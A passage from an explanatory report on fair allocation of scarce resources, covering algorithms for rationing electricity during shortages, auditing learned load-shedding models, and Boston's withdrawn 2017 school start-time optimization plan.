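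The programs also rely on good forecasts of each home's demand. When the researchers added large forecast errors, the guaranteed share of demand fell from 75 to 67 percent under the comfort version and from 80 to 71 percent under the other.

Measuring need by past consumption creates two further problems. If a home's use peaks at 1.5 kW in the evening and its oxygen concentrator draws 0.3 kW all night, its comfort value is only 0.2 at 3 a.m., when an outage could be most dangerous. The method could also reinforce its own cuts. The simulation assumed that comfort doesn't depend on earlier outages, but a real meter records no consumption while the power is off. If one of the last four Mondays had an outage at 7 p.m., the home's average for that hour would drop by a quarter, making the solver more likely to cut its power at that time again. To prevent this, a utility would need to exclude outage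 hours from the average.

### Homes with different demands

*Fairly Wired* defines need differently, counting only how long a home has power, not when. Its leximin rule helps the worst-off home first and then the next worst-off. Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi argue that ignoring timing is becoming more realistic as home batteries spread in developing countries, since a family with a battery can store power for later. Timing would still matter to a family without one.

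In the model, a home benefits only if its full demand is met, so sharing is harder when homes have different demands. Suppose a station can supply a total of 6 kW all day to four homes, each with its own wire. Home A needs 1 kW, B needs 2 kW, C needs 3 kW and D needs 4 kW.

A solver that maximizes total hours of connection keeps A, B and C on all day. They use exactly 6 kW, and D never gets power, because connecting it would mean disconnecting C and either A or B.

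Leximin starts with the worst-off home. C and D can't be on together, since they need 7 kW, so the most that both can be guaranteed is 12 hours each. A and B can both run alongside C, but while D is on, only 2 kW remains, enough for A or B but not both. Giving B all 12 of those hours would leave A with 12 hours and B with 24, which satisfies the max-min rule because every home has at least 12. Leximin then raises the next worst-off home, so it divides those 12 hours equally between A and B.

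| Hours per day | Homes with power | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A, B and C | 6 kW |
| 6 | A and D | 5 kW |
| 6 | B and D | 6 kW |

A and B therefore get 18 hours each, and C and D get 12. The total falls from 72 home-hours to 60, a price of fairness of 17 percent. A rule requiring equal hours would cut A and B to 12 without giving C or D any more. D still receives the most energy, 48 kWh compared with 18 for A, so a planner who wanted to share energy equally would object.

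The example also shows how a method that only maximizes weighted sums can find a leximin plan. If every home has a weight of 1, the solver selects A, B and C, for a score of 3. If D has a weight of 2, all three combinations in the table score 3, so the solver could return any of them. The algorithm adjusts the weights to find useful combinations and then sets how long to use each.

The underlying technique was designed for lotteries, in which each combination has some probability of winning. Hartman and colleagues turn each probability into a share of the day, so that no home depends on the luck of a single draw. A combination with a one-quarter chance, for example, runs for six hours.

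For a branching network, the algorithm works inward from the farthest homes. At each point, it records the least power needed to reach each possible score while keeping every connected home's path to the station switched on. Rounding the weights keeps this record small enough to compute quickly but introduces a small error. The method's accuracy and speed are proven, but the work includes no tests with real household data. It also assumes constant demand and supply, while a real utility would have to recalculate as people turned appliances on and off.

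### A mechanism that remembers past shortages

*A Stateful Stochastic Allocation Mechanism with Fairness Guarantees for Networked Electricity Systems* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a way to correct unequal service over time. For each point on the grid, the mechanism compares the energy delivered so far with the energy customers there wanted. A point that received 70 percent of the energy wanted has a shortfall of 0.3. The mechanism uses these shortfalls to change the odds in a lottery, whereas the running tallies for wildfire shutoffs used past losses as a penalty in the solver's objective.

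It works in short intervals, such as half an hour, and supplies essential demand first. Requests that can wait then compete for what remains:

1. The mechanism draws a service tier at random. In the tests, the premium, middle and basic tiers had weights of 4, 2 and 1.
2. It draws a request from that tier, with odds proportional to (0.01 + shortfall)^1.5.
3. It schedules the request if the network has room, and keeps drawing until no power or no requests remain.
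4. It updates the shortfall at every point.

Suppose two requests are in the same tier, one from a point with a shortfall of 0.3 and the other from a point with a shortfall of 0.05. The request from the point with the larger shortfall has about a 92 percent chance of going first. If neither point had a shortfall, each request would have an even chance. The small added constant keeps well-served points from being shut out completely.

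Sweeney tested the mechanism on standard networks with 14, 57 and 118 buses. To put the 30 percent of buses farthest from a generator at a disadvantage, Sweeney raised their demand by 80 percent. Supply fell to between 55 and 65 percent of normal in two periods and rose to about twice normal in two others. On the 57-bus network, the worst-served bus had at one point received 38 percent of its energy demand when the mechanism ignored past shortages. When the mechanism took them into account, the lowest figure stayed above 72 percent.

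Memory helped only during the shortages, which is when people need it. Once supply recovered, service evened out with or without memory, so the evening out is not evidence that memory works.

Sweeney also proves that each point's service ratio approaches its target over time, assuming that every point keeps getting chances to receive power and that its shortfall tends to shrink. The target in the tests was 100 percent of demand, which can't be met in a permanent shortage. If supply always covers only 60 percent of demand, the average ratio can't exceed 60 percent. A country with chronic shortages would need a lower common target, such as 60 percent for everyone, and evidence that the mechanism reaches it.

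The tests also never loaded any line on the 57-bus network above about 3 percent of its capacity. The results are therefore little evidence about places that are badly served because their line is full, where a higher priority can't bring in more power.

The tiers can undo some of the fairness. Memory affects the odds only within a tier, so however large a basic customer's shortfall, the mechanism still draws the basic tier one time in seven, compared with four in seven for premium. If customers pay for their tier, income again affects who keeps power. The mechanism also keeps its memory by grid point rather than by household, so a badly served family at a well-served point gets no extra priority.

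### Protecting a patient and cutting off a debtor

With household switching, Duke could exempt only the homes of its medical customers, whom it could not protect by exempting their feeders. Suppose a quarter of homes must be without power at any time, so each home loses power for six hours a day. If the utility exempts 3 percent of homes for medical reasons, everyone else's outage grows by only about 11 minutes a day.

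The utility would need an accurate register, which California's experience shows is hard to build. It would also need smart meters that respond faster in an emergency than those in Texas could in 2021. In Sweeney's mechanism, someone would also have to classify the medical equipment as essential demand.

The same switch can single out a family that owes money. NEPRA has ordered K-Electric to do this to defaulters, which is fairer to paying neighbors than cutting the whole feeder. But the family may be poor, or may include the person on a ventilator. If a solver ranked homes by the revenue they bring in, the first homes it cut in every shortage would be those that didn't pay, like feeder C in the three-feeder example. Reporters and regulators who would notice a blackout on a whole street may miss one at a single home.

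Household switching can also fail to stop electricity theft, because an illegal tap on the wire bypasses the meter and stays live when the meter is switched off. The easiest customers to cut off are those with a legal connection and an unpaid bill. This is a reason to use bundled cables and inspections against theft rather than rely on smart meters.

A utility could reduce the danger by keeping payment records out of the rationing software and collecting debts through a separate process, with notice, a chance to appeal and a check for medical need. In South Africa, the utility should also check whether the household qualifies for Free Basic Electricity, since nearly three quarters of eligible customers are not registered. The retrofitted meters can also set thresholds, so a utility might be able to limit a household in debt to enough power for a few lights and a medical device instead of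 cutting it off.

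## Machine learning that chooses which load to cut

A solver can share out a shortage fairly only if it finishes in time. Rotating outages usually leave enough time. In New Orleans in May 2025, after receiving the order, Entergy's operators took 19 minutes to cut their first 75 MW, so a program that took several seconds to pick feeders would hardly have delayed them. But when a large generator fails without warning, the frequency can drop within seconds, and automatic relays cut the feeders assigned to them in advance. A fairer plan would have to be calculated before the failure, which can take hours on a large grid.

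Researchers have therefore trained neural networks on solutions from slow solvers, so that most of the computation happens before an emergency. So far, they have tested these models only in simulation.

### A shortage with fairness limits

Zhou and colleagues, at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, start from a conventional optimization problem. Let sᵢ be the share of demand that the operator cuts at bus i, and dᵢ the demand there. The solver must

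> minimize generation cost + λ Σᵢ sᵢ dᵢ
>
> subject to: power balance at every bus; generator and line limits; 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ the largest cut allowed at bus i
>
> and three fairness limits: sᵢ ≤ γ × the average cut; |sᵢ − sⱼ| ≤ δ for every pair of buses; Σᵢ sᵢ vᵢₖ ≤ ε for every social feature k

The researchers set λ, the weight on lost load, at 10,000. Under the first fairness limit, if γ is 1.5, no bus can lose more than 1.5 times the average percentage of load. The second limit caps the gap between any two buses, which requires 2,628 comparisons on a 73-bus network. In the third, vᵢₖ is bus i's score, from 0 to 1, on one of five features: disability, language, minority status, transportation, and housing type.

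The third limit favors places with high scores, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a way to make cuts independent of these features. Suppose two buses have disability scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Cutting both by 20 percent gives a sum of 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2, so if ε is 0.1, equal cuts break the limit. The solver has to move most of the cut to the second bus. The limit is a form of vertical fairness, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the shortage deepens and cuts grow.

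The scores are also very coarse, because the 73 buses cover an area of about 250 by 250 miles between Los Angeles and Las Vegas.

### Predicting which limits bind

Most of the limits in such a problem have room to spare at the best solution. The few that the solution reaches are called binding. If an operator knew in advance which limits would bind, a computer could treat those as equations, ignore the rest and calculate the plan without searching for it.

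A small example from the study shows how. Three buses need 20, 30 and 40 MW, and two generators can supply at most 30 and 50 MW, so the operator must cut 10 MW. The first two buses can lose at most 10 percent each and the third 20 percent, and no bus can lose more than 1.5 times the average percentage. Suppose the binding limits are the two generators' maximum outputs and the caps on the first two buses. Those buses then lose 2 and 3 MW, and the third must lose the remaining 5 MW, or 12.5 percent. (The paper prints this as 0.1, presumably rounded.) On a larger network, the computer solves more linear equations in the same way.

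The neural network uses the demand at the buses to predict which limits bind. To train it, Zhou and colleagues solved the full problem for 2,500 combinations of demand on the 73-bus power network. Only six limits changed between binding and not binding, in seven different patterns, so the neural network had only six yes-or-no answers to learn. Training took under ten seconds, and the predictions were 99.46 percent accurate.

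The solver took a median of 6.13 seconds to find a plan. Solving the equations took 0.0003 seconds, about 20,000 times faster. The 0.0003 seconds excludes the time for the network's prediction, which should be very short because the network is so small.

### When the prediction is wrong

If the model correctly predicts which limits will bind and the problem has only one best solution, the equations give exactly the solver's plan, including its fairness limits. If the prediction is wrong, the equations still enforce power balance and the limits the model predicted would bind, but the plan may violate limits the model left out.

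If demand at the third bus in the example falls from 40 to 34 MW, the operator needs to cut only 4 MW. If the model still predicted the old pattern, the first two buses would lose 5 MW between them and the third would have a cut of minus 1 MW, meaning it would get 1 MW more than its customers want. If demand there rises to 44 MW instead, the same pattern cuts the third bus by 20.5 percent, which breaks both its cap and the fairness limit. No plan can then satisfy every limit. The equations would still produce the 20.5 percent cut, whereas a solver would report that no plan works, and somebody would have to decide which limit to relax.

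Software could catch both errors by checking each plan against all the original limits before anyone opens a switch. This check takes almost no time because it only puts known numbers into known formulas. If a plan failed, the operator could fall back on the slower solver or a fixed rotation. Zhou and colleagues don't describe such a check, but a real system would need one to enforce its fairness rule in every emergency. Staff would also need to practice the fallback, as Duke's failed rotation tool showed in 2022.

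A second problem is that the best plan may not be unique. In the example, cuts of 10, 7 and 14.75 percent also add up to 10 MW and satisfy every limit. The objective counts every megawatt equally, so the two plans score the same. The training examples contain whichever one the solver happened to return, and a model trained on them will tend to repeat that choice. Adding a tally of past outages to the objective, as in the wildfire simulations, would settle ties in favor of places that have already lost power.

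The accuracy figure also depends heavily on the training data. Zhou and colleagues varied demand at only two of the 73 buses, in steps of 5 MW, and left the lines and generators unchanged. A heat wave raises demand almost everywhere, and a storm takes lines out of service, so the conditions that cause shortages would produce patterns missing from the model's training data. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to patterns with too few examples and suggest smaller steps. Smaller steps should help only within the range they tested.

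Even within that range, the 99.46 percent accuracy is an average over individual limits. With six limits to predict, between 0.5 and 3.2 percent of plans could contain at least one mistake, depending on how often mistakes occur in the same plan. Mistakes may also be more common where fairness is at stake, since one reason the pattern changes is that a fairness limit starts to bind.

### What a Gini cap costs

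Zhou and colleagues don't report how much extra load is cut because of their fairness limits. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* reports this for a different rule, using a conventional solver rather than machine learning. The rule caps the Gini coefficient of the percentage of load cut at each bus, which is 0 when every bus loses the same percentage.

The researchers doubled demand on a 14-bus test network to 518 MW and removed its largest generator. The remaining generators could produce 440 MW, so the operator had to cut at least 78 MW. Without an effective cap, all the cuts fell on three buses. One of them, Bus 14, lost almost all of its 30 MW because of its position on the network. With a cap of 0.05, the cuts spread across the network at roughly 16 percent per bus.

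The stricter cap added 1.03 MW to the total cut and 1.27 percent to the cost. At the Texas ratio of 250 homes per megawatt, about 260 more homes would lose power, while most of the 7,500 or so at Bus 14 would keep theirs. That is a very good trade, but the test conditions favored it. Every megawatt-hour had the same value, $500,000, so moving a cut from one bus to another did not in itself raise the cost. The lines were also intact, so power could reach every bus and the cap did not force any levelling down.

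### Learned line switching for wildfire risk

Utilities have more time to plan a wildfire shutoff than to respond to a failed generator, but the calculation is much harder. On a realistic model of California's grid, a solver can take more than 24 hours to find the best set of lines to switch off, and by then the weather forecast is out of date.

In *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk*, Huang, Dilkina and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to shorten the search. Their program minimizes the amount of load cut while keeping the total fire risk of the live lines below a limit. They ran a commercial solver for up to 24 hours on each of 432 difficult days from 2020 and 2021 and saved the ten best plans for each day. They then trained a neural network on these plans to estimate how likely each line was to stay on in a good plan. For a new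 day, the method keeps the 70 percent of switchable lines with the highest estimates switched on and gives the solver 30 minutes to decide the rest.

Over 54 test days, the learned method's average score was 15.14, compared with 29.60 for the solver running alone for 30 minutes. The score combines the load cut with a small penalty for switching, and lower is better. In 30 minutes, the solver alone did only slightly better than a simple risk threshold. With up to 24 hours, the solver did somewhat better than the learned method.

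This design has a stronger guarantee than the one for sudden shortages, because a solver still makes the final decision and checks it against every limit. A poor prediction can increase the lost load or leave the solver without a workable plan, but it can't produce a plan that breaks the risk limit. The method always found a workable plan on the test days.

However, the study does not measure who bears the remaining cuts. Huang and colleagues report total scores and how quickly the solver reached them. They map the lost load for one day in March 2021 but do not compare communities or protect critical loads. The program also plans for a single hour, so it keeps no record of who lost power the day before.

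Cutting much less load probably benefits many people, including vulnerable ones. The remaining cuts could still fall on the same few places every time, as with the village with the long line. Huang and colleagues mention fairness as a possible extension, but adding a fairness term only at the last step might achieve little, because the network learned from plans that ignored fairness and the solver can't switch off lines that the method has already fixed in place. The researchers would probably need to solve the training examples again with the fairness term included.

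### Errors that an average hides

Developers usually judge a learned model by its average error, which can be low even when one neighborhood gets a bad result. Suppose two models each divide a shortage among 100 feeders. The first matches the fair plan at 98 of them, but cuts one feeder by 20 percentage points too much and another by 20 too little. The second is off by one point at every feeder. The average error is 0.4 points for the first model and 1 point for the second, so a developer would choose the first, even if it overcut the same feeder every time.

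*Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a proposed cut would leave a 14-bus grid stable. Its overall score was 0.92 out of 1, but it identified only 68 percent of the stable options, missing about 190 out of 599. The overall score was high because three quarters of the cases were unstable, and the model identified 99 percent of those. Rejecting a safe cut is much less dangerous than approving an unsafe one, but it can still be unfair. If the model keeps rejecting safe plans that would cut one feeder, that feeder stays on and others lose power instead.

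Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to plan the output of power plants. Earlier researchers had measured the mismatch between supply and demand across the whole grid, so 5 MW too much at one bus could hide 5 MW too little at another. Giraud and colleagues also report the error at each bus. A bus with no generator can't make up a shortfall locally, so some customers may lose power.

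A test set may not include the worst case. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) describes neural networks that performed well on average, then calculates the largest violations of physical limits that any allowed input could cause. These were on average 255 times larger than the test set had suggested.

Giraud and colleagues included such worst-case calculations in training, which greatly reduced the possible violations. They then checked all the operating limits on networks of up to 793 buses. They didn't study fairness, but a cap on the gap between two buses' cuts is a simpler formula than a limit on the current in a line, so the same approach should work for a model that predicts cuts directly. A regulator would have a guarantee about the gap for every level of demand in the range checked, instead of a good average on past cases.

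### What utilities let AI do in late 2026

Utilities mostly use AI for forecasts, inspections and customer service. According to Utility Dive, Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses it to find equipment problems early and to improve its maps. The New York Power Authority analyzes drone data to manage vegetation. National Grid has a system that helps free up grid capacity to connect very large customers.

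Some of these uses could affect who loses power. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to use a Google weather model in its demand forecasts. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said a one-degree error can change demand by about 100 MW. A better forecast would make shortages like Duke's in 2022 less likely, which would help everyone on the rotation list. Santee Cooper also plans to let AI agents carry out some multistep processes on their own, but it declined to say which. Wilson said people would remain accountable and manage the risks.

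The nearest commercial equivalent to a learned load-shedding system serves data centers. Emerald AI's software turns a utility's request for a cut into actions such as changing the computing workload or drawing on stored energy. The utility decides when to ask, but both sides agree in advance on the minimum notice and the maximum size, length and frequency of cuts. The data center also sets a floor that protects its critical work. Households that depend on medical equipment would benefit greatly from the same terms, but they get none of them when they are put on a rotation list for power cuts.

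Advocates of AI tools say that regulators' repeated rejections have discouraged utilities, as Colman (2026) reports in *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*. A report from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, written with industry groups, says adoption will depend partly on trusted data, validation and regulators' confidence.

In September 2026, New York's regulators ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for managing them, so that the regulators could learn more before deciding what to allow. The filings must also state what kind of model each utility uses, and the first were due within 60 days, according to The News International. The regulators listed algorithmic bias and poor transparency among the risks, and said the real extent of AI use was unclear. An inventory should show whether a utility has begun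 using a model to choose which load to cut, but not whose power the model cut.

### Reconstructing a decision

An auditor needs a record of each decision to find that out. The expert Wilden cites doubts that most utilities could produce such records for their AI systems.

For a model like Zhou and colleagues', keeping such a record would be easy. The model takes a list of demands and produces a list of cuts, and the predicted binding limits explain much of the result. They might show, for example, that one bus lost 10 percent because it had reached its cap, and that the next bus had to make up the difference. The utility would need to save the demands, the cuts and the predicted limits, together with the model version, the fairness settings and any manual changes. The actions of an AI agent that reads documents and carries out a series of steps are much harder to reconstruct, because they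 can depend on everything the agent read along the way.

With good records, an auditor can also rerun the slow solver after the event. Its six-second run time may be too long while the frequency is falling, but it is fine for an audit. The auditor can compare the model's cuts with the solver's for each feeder and keep the results from every event.

Suppose the model cut one feeder by more than the solver would have in 18 out of 20 emergencies. If errors in either direction were equally likely, this would happen to a given feeder by chance about once in 5,000 times, and the chance of it happening to at least one of 100 feeders would be about 2 percent. The pattern could be completely hidden in an average over the whole network, since other feeders would have lost less than they should have.

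Rerunning the solver won't reveal bad data, however. Entergy's New Orleans database contained mislabeled feeders in 2021, and an exact solver using it would have made the same mistakes as a learned model. The auditor therefore also has to check the saved inputs against the same meter data and feeder maps that an audit of a fixed rotation needs.

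## Boston's school bus and start-time algorithm

Convenient school start times, like electricity, can be scarce. In 2017, Boston Public Schools used a conventional optimizer, not a learned model, to plan how to allocate them. The optimizer's designers considered equity, but the district withdrew the plan 15 days after families saw it.

### Why one school's start time affects the others

A Boston school bus carries pupils for one school at a time, but it can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. Suppose three schools need ten buses each, and every trip takes just under an hour. If the schools start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all three. If the last school moves to 8:30, the district needs 20 buses, and if the first does too, it needs 30. Parents tend to prefer a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but under the cheapest schedule most schools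 start outside that window.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) report in *From School Buses to Start Times* that Boston spent more than a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transport, the most per student in the country. The three MIT researchers, one of whom had helped introduce the concept of the price of fairness, won the district's competition to find better bus routes.

Staff had drawn the routes by hand. For each school, the new program assigns pupils to stops, links the stops into trips, and produces several sets of routes, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that buses can move easily from one school to the next. The cheapest routes for a single school may be so long that its buses finish too late to serve another, which raises the cost for the whole city.

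The program's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual routes. The district cautiously removed only 50 buses in the fall of 2017, saving almost $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, and the program kept every ride under an hour, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*. This part of the project drew little opposition.

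### The old schedule

Changing the start times as well could have reduced the fleet to 450 buses. It was also a chance to correct an unfair schedule. A 1990 policy had sorted schools into three start times and required them to rotate every five years, but the district never enforced the rotation, and most schools kept their 1990 times.

By 2017, elementary schools started later in wealthier neighborhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. The city's superintendent, Tommy Chang, told a public meeting that 31 percent of Black and 27 percent of Latino elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 10 percent of white pupils, according to GBH (2017). (Route Fifty gives similar figures for Black and white students of all ages, but about three quarters of high school students started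 before 8:00, so the figures probably apply only to elementary schools.)

### Several goals in one sum

To choose new times, the program estimates how well each pair of schools could share buses at every combination of start times. It combines this with the district's other goals and looks for a schedule that will

> minimize Σₖ wₖ × (cost of the schedule on goal k)

Policymakers set the weights, wₖ. After consulting the public, the district chose four main goals: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to spend in classrooms. It also wanted to achieve them equitably. The researchers' appendix shows how to include equity as a further cost:

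> (average cost for one group of schools − average cost for another)²

Like the range penalty in the wildfire simulations, this term allows levelling down. If it compares the shares of pupils who start before 8:00, the gap between 31 and 10 percent gives a penalty of 0.21², or 0.044. Lowering the 31 percent to 10 would reduce the penalty to zero, but so would raising both shares to 50 percent. Only the program's other goals can give the first result a better score.

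Accounts differ on how equity entered the final plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito writes that the team factored equity in, but Chang told parents the schedule would be more balanced because race was not used in making it. Both could be right if the program compared groups of schools without using pupils' race.

### What the plan would have changed

The Boston School Committee approved the policy unanimously on December 6, 2017, and the district published the new start times the next day. About 85 percent of schools would change their start times.

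| Measure | Old schedule | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting after 8:00 | 27% | 94% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Elementary schools starting at 7:15 | 6 | 29 |

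For young children, the plan removed the racial gap in early starts by giving every group more early starts. QUEST, a parents' group, asked whether a plan is good just because it shares hardship equally (QUEST's *School committee members call for board to ‘revisit’ bell times*). High school students gained and fewer young children would go home in the dark, so the plan was not pure levelling down. But Chang and committee members acknowledged that little research existed on the effects of starting elementary school so early.

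Across all ages, about 54 percent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started school between 8:00 and 9:00, according to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. Under the old schedule, 39 percent of white students started in that window. These figures combine gains for teenagers with losses for young children, so a family whose only child was five would have seen only the loss.

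### Who objected

Seventeen schools, mostly elementary and K-8, would have started at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Opponents collected more than 8,000 signatures, and over 80 people signed up to speak at the committee's next meeting.

An early start also means an early finish, which is a serious problem for a parent with a fixed shift. Jovani Fox, a single mother, told a public meeting that her five-year-old's school day would begin at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and end at 1:15. The Dorchester Reporter (2017) wrote that she would then have to pay for care until 6:00. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, told the committee that she already couldn't afford after-school programs. Boston Public Schools' slide deck *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) quotes a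 parent who wanted the day to end late "so I can work until 5."

*5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) quotes a parent's essay on the cost of after-school care. Care for two children from 3:25 to 6:00 at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. At the same hourly rate, care from 1:15 to 6:00 would cost almost $1,300, or about 60 percent of that family's income, compared with 13 percent for a family earning $10,000 a month.

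None of the four main goals included these bills. Another school charged $325 a month per child for after-school care, or $3,250 over ten months. If the plan had made families buy that care for 3,100 more children, they would have paid about $10 million a year, as much as the highest savings officials cited at the meeting Fox attended, though other estimates of the savings went up to $20 million. Some families would have spent less on care before school, so the net cost is unknown. But when an objective includes the district's savings on buses and leaves out what parents spend on childcare, a cost shifted from the district to parents can look like a saving.

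The new schedule would also have affected medically dependent children. Lucy Karp, aged three, was fed overnight through a tube and went to school with a nurse, and her family needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. Her school, the Henderson, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30. About 42 percent of its 852 students had special needs, and the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students.

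The program gave extra weight to the preferences of schools with many special education students, and the Henderson's parents and staff overwhelmingly preferred a start time between 8:00 and 8:30. But the program combined preferences with other goals in a weighted sum, so those goals could outweigh a school's preferences. Only a fixed limit on the school's start time would have guaranteed an exception. Officials argued that early buses were more reliable, which would matter to these families, but many of them still opposed the change.

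Many high school students and their parents welcomed the later start, and one Henderson mother of three looked forward to having her children home earlier.

### A fairer schedule or a burden on less flexible families

Ito, who was then at MIT, initially opposed the plan and helped write a newspaper article against it. He changed his mind after meeting the researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all the protesters were white, although white families made up only about 15 percent of the school population. Ito concluded that the plan was better overall, that it took an advantage away from privileged families, and that the public had never understood its purpose. Goodman similarly describes the algorithm as a scapegoat for anger about a large and sudden change.

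The figures partly support this view. The share of elementary pupils with early starts would have risen by almost 40 percentage points among white pupils and by less than 20 among Black pupils. White families as a group therefore had more to lose, and many of the loudest protesters may have been defending good start times that other families had never had.

But parents who work evenings or can't pay a babysitter are likely to be missing from a photograph of a meeting, so it doesn't show who would suffer most. The Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups opposed the plan on behalf of families of color. They argued that parents of color more often have lower-wage jobs with little flexibility, so the same change in hours would hurt them more (Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*). Peak pricing poses the same problem for households that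 can't change when they use electricity.

Defenders of the plan pointed out that it distributed start times much more equally than the old schedule. Civil rights groups were concerned with how those times would affect families. The district's survey could not show whether poorer families wanted different times for their young children, because too few people responded at some schools, and response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the plan shared early starts more equally, but not the stronger claim that it would have left poor families better off.

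### What families knew before the vote

Boston's plan was arguably fair in its results, at least for start times, but there is only a weak case that its procedure was fair, meaning that the people affected could influence the decision while it could still change.

The district consulted widely, but mostly through surveys and online comments. Goodman counts 17 community meetings and about 10,000 people reached. By mid-November, the district had survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, and 1,660 online comments. Just over 300 people had come to the 17 meetings, an average of about 18 at each.

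The survey asked people how much they liked various start times for their own child or themselves, but not whether they would accept a 7:15 start at an elementary school so that a high school could start later. In a statement published by the Boston Teachers Union, the Boston Education Justice Alliance said that nobody at the meetings knew the process would increase the number of schools starting at 7:30 or earlier.

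Families could not have checked their new times before the vote, because the final schedule was not ready. *Many Boston high-school students will get to sleep in a bit later* (adamg, 2017) reported that members of the MIT team were supposed to finish it overnight after the committee approved the policy. People could support later high school starts in general without knowing that their six-year-old would have to get up at 5:30.

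Special education parents had a similar experience. Lucy's father, Roy Karp, writes in *BPS Parent* that their advisory council learned of the new policy only two days before its announcement. He quotes another parent's objection that "you can’t have equity without an equitable process." The district's slides list a meeting with the council on November 13, more than three weeks before the announcement. Both accounts could be true if that meeting covered only general priorities.

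Better consultation could also have improved the result. Parents like Fox could have told the district about childcare costs, and officials could have added a penalty for very early finishes. The program could already limit how far each school's time moved. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council and later mayor, wanted no school to change by more than an hour a year. Under that rule, moving a school from 9:30 to 7:15 would take three years. Families would have more time to rearrange work and childcare, but the final schedule would be just as hard on them.

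Goodman suggests letting families experiment with the model before a decision and see how a change at one school would affect the rest, but neither option was available. The district's advice for coping with the new times included letters to employers and transfers to another school, but not asking for a school's time to be recalculated. Ito favors deliberative polling, in which a representative group of residents debates the choices over several days. Unlike an online tool, this would help with the problem of unrepresentative turnout.

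The protest was not a fair procedure either. It gave the most influence to people who were organized and free to attend, and its success preserved a schedule in which Black children were three times as likely as white children to start early. Goodman thinks a public process might have led to more stability and less equity. If so, a fair procedure could have produced a less equal result. The algorithm "is not able to make a political decision," as Martin told Sparks (2019) in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*, so the district would then have had to decide how much inequality to accept for the sake of public consent.

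### After the withdrawal

Chang put the new start times on hold and called ten public meetings. On December 22, he withdrew the new times for the coming year. He left his job six months later, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*. The civil rights groups welcomed the delay but still wanted high schools to start later, with schedules planned around students' jobs and the care many of them give younger siblings. They also asked that any future equity assessment cover more than the equal distribution of start times (Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*).

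The district kept the routing program, which was in its third year of use when Route Fifty described it. Staff ran it each summer and adjusted the routes by hand during the year. In 2018, the researchers worked with the Boston Globe on a public simulation of the start-time choices. A tool like this might have helped before the vote. *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets*, by Delarue and co-authors, describes how San Francisco later used optimization tools to adopt later starts and cut bus costs, so Boston's failure does not mean such changes are politically impossible.

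Boston has since moved almost all its schools to start times of 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that most buses can make three runs each morning, according to the City of Boston. This reduces the number of buses needed, but some children still have the earliest and latest start times. Which schools start at 7:30 now determines whether Black and Latino children have a disproportionate share of early starts.

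Three runs also leave less room for delay, because a bus that is late for its first school may be late for the next two. Bertsimas and colleagues allowed for this by having buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school began. Late buses remain a problem, and in March 2026 the district's head of transportation said he was trying to hire and train more drivers (Wintersmith, 2026, *Boston Public School parents rail about late school buses at hearing*). The Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026) found that one bus to the Curley K-8 School was late more than 150 times in a year. Its riders lost up to 1,933 minutes of class, or about a week of school, and a citywide on-time rate would hardly show that loss.
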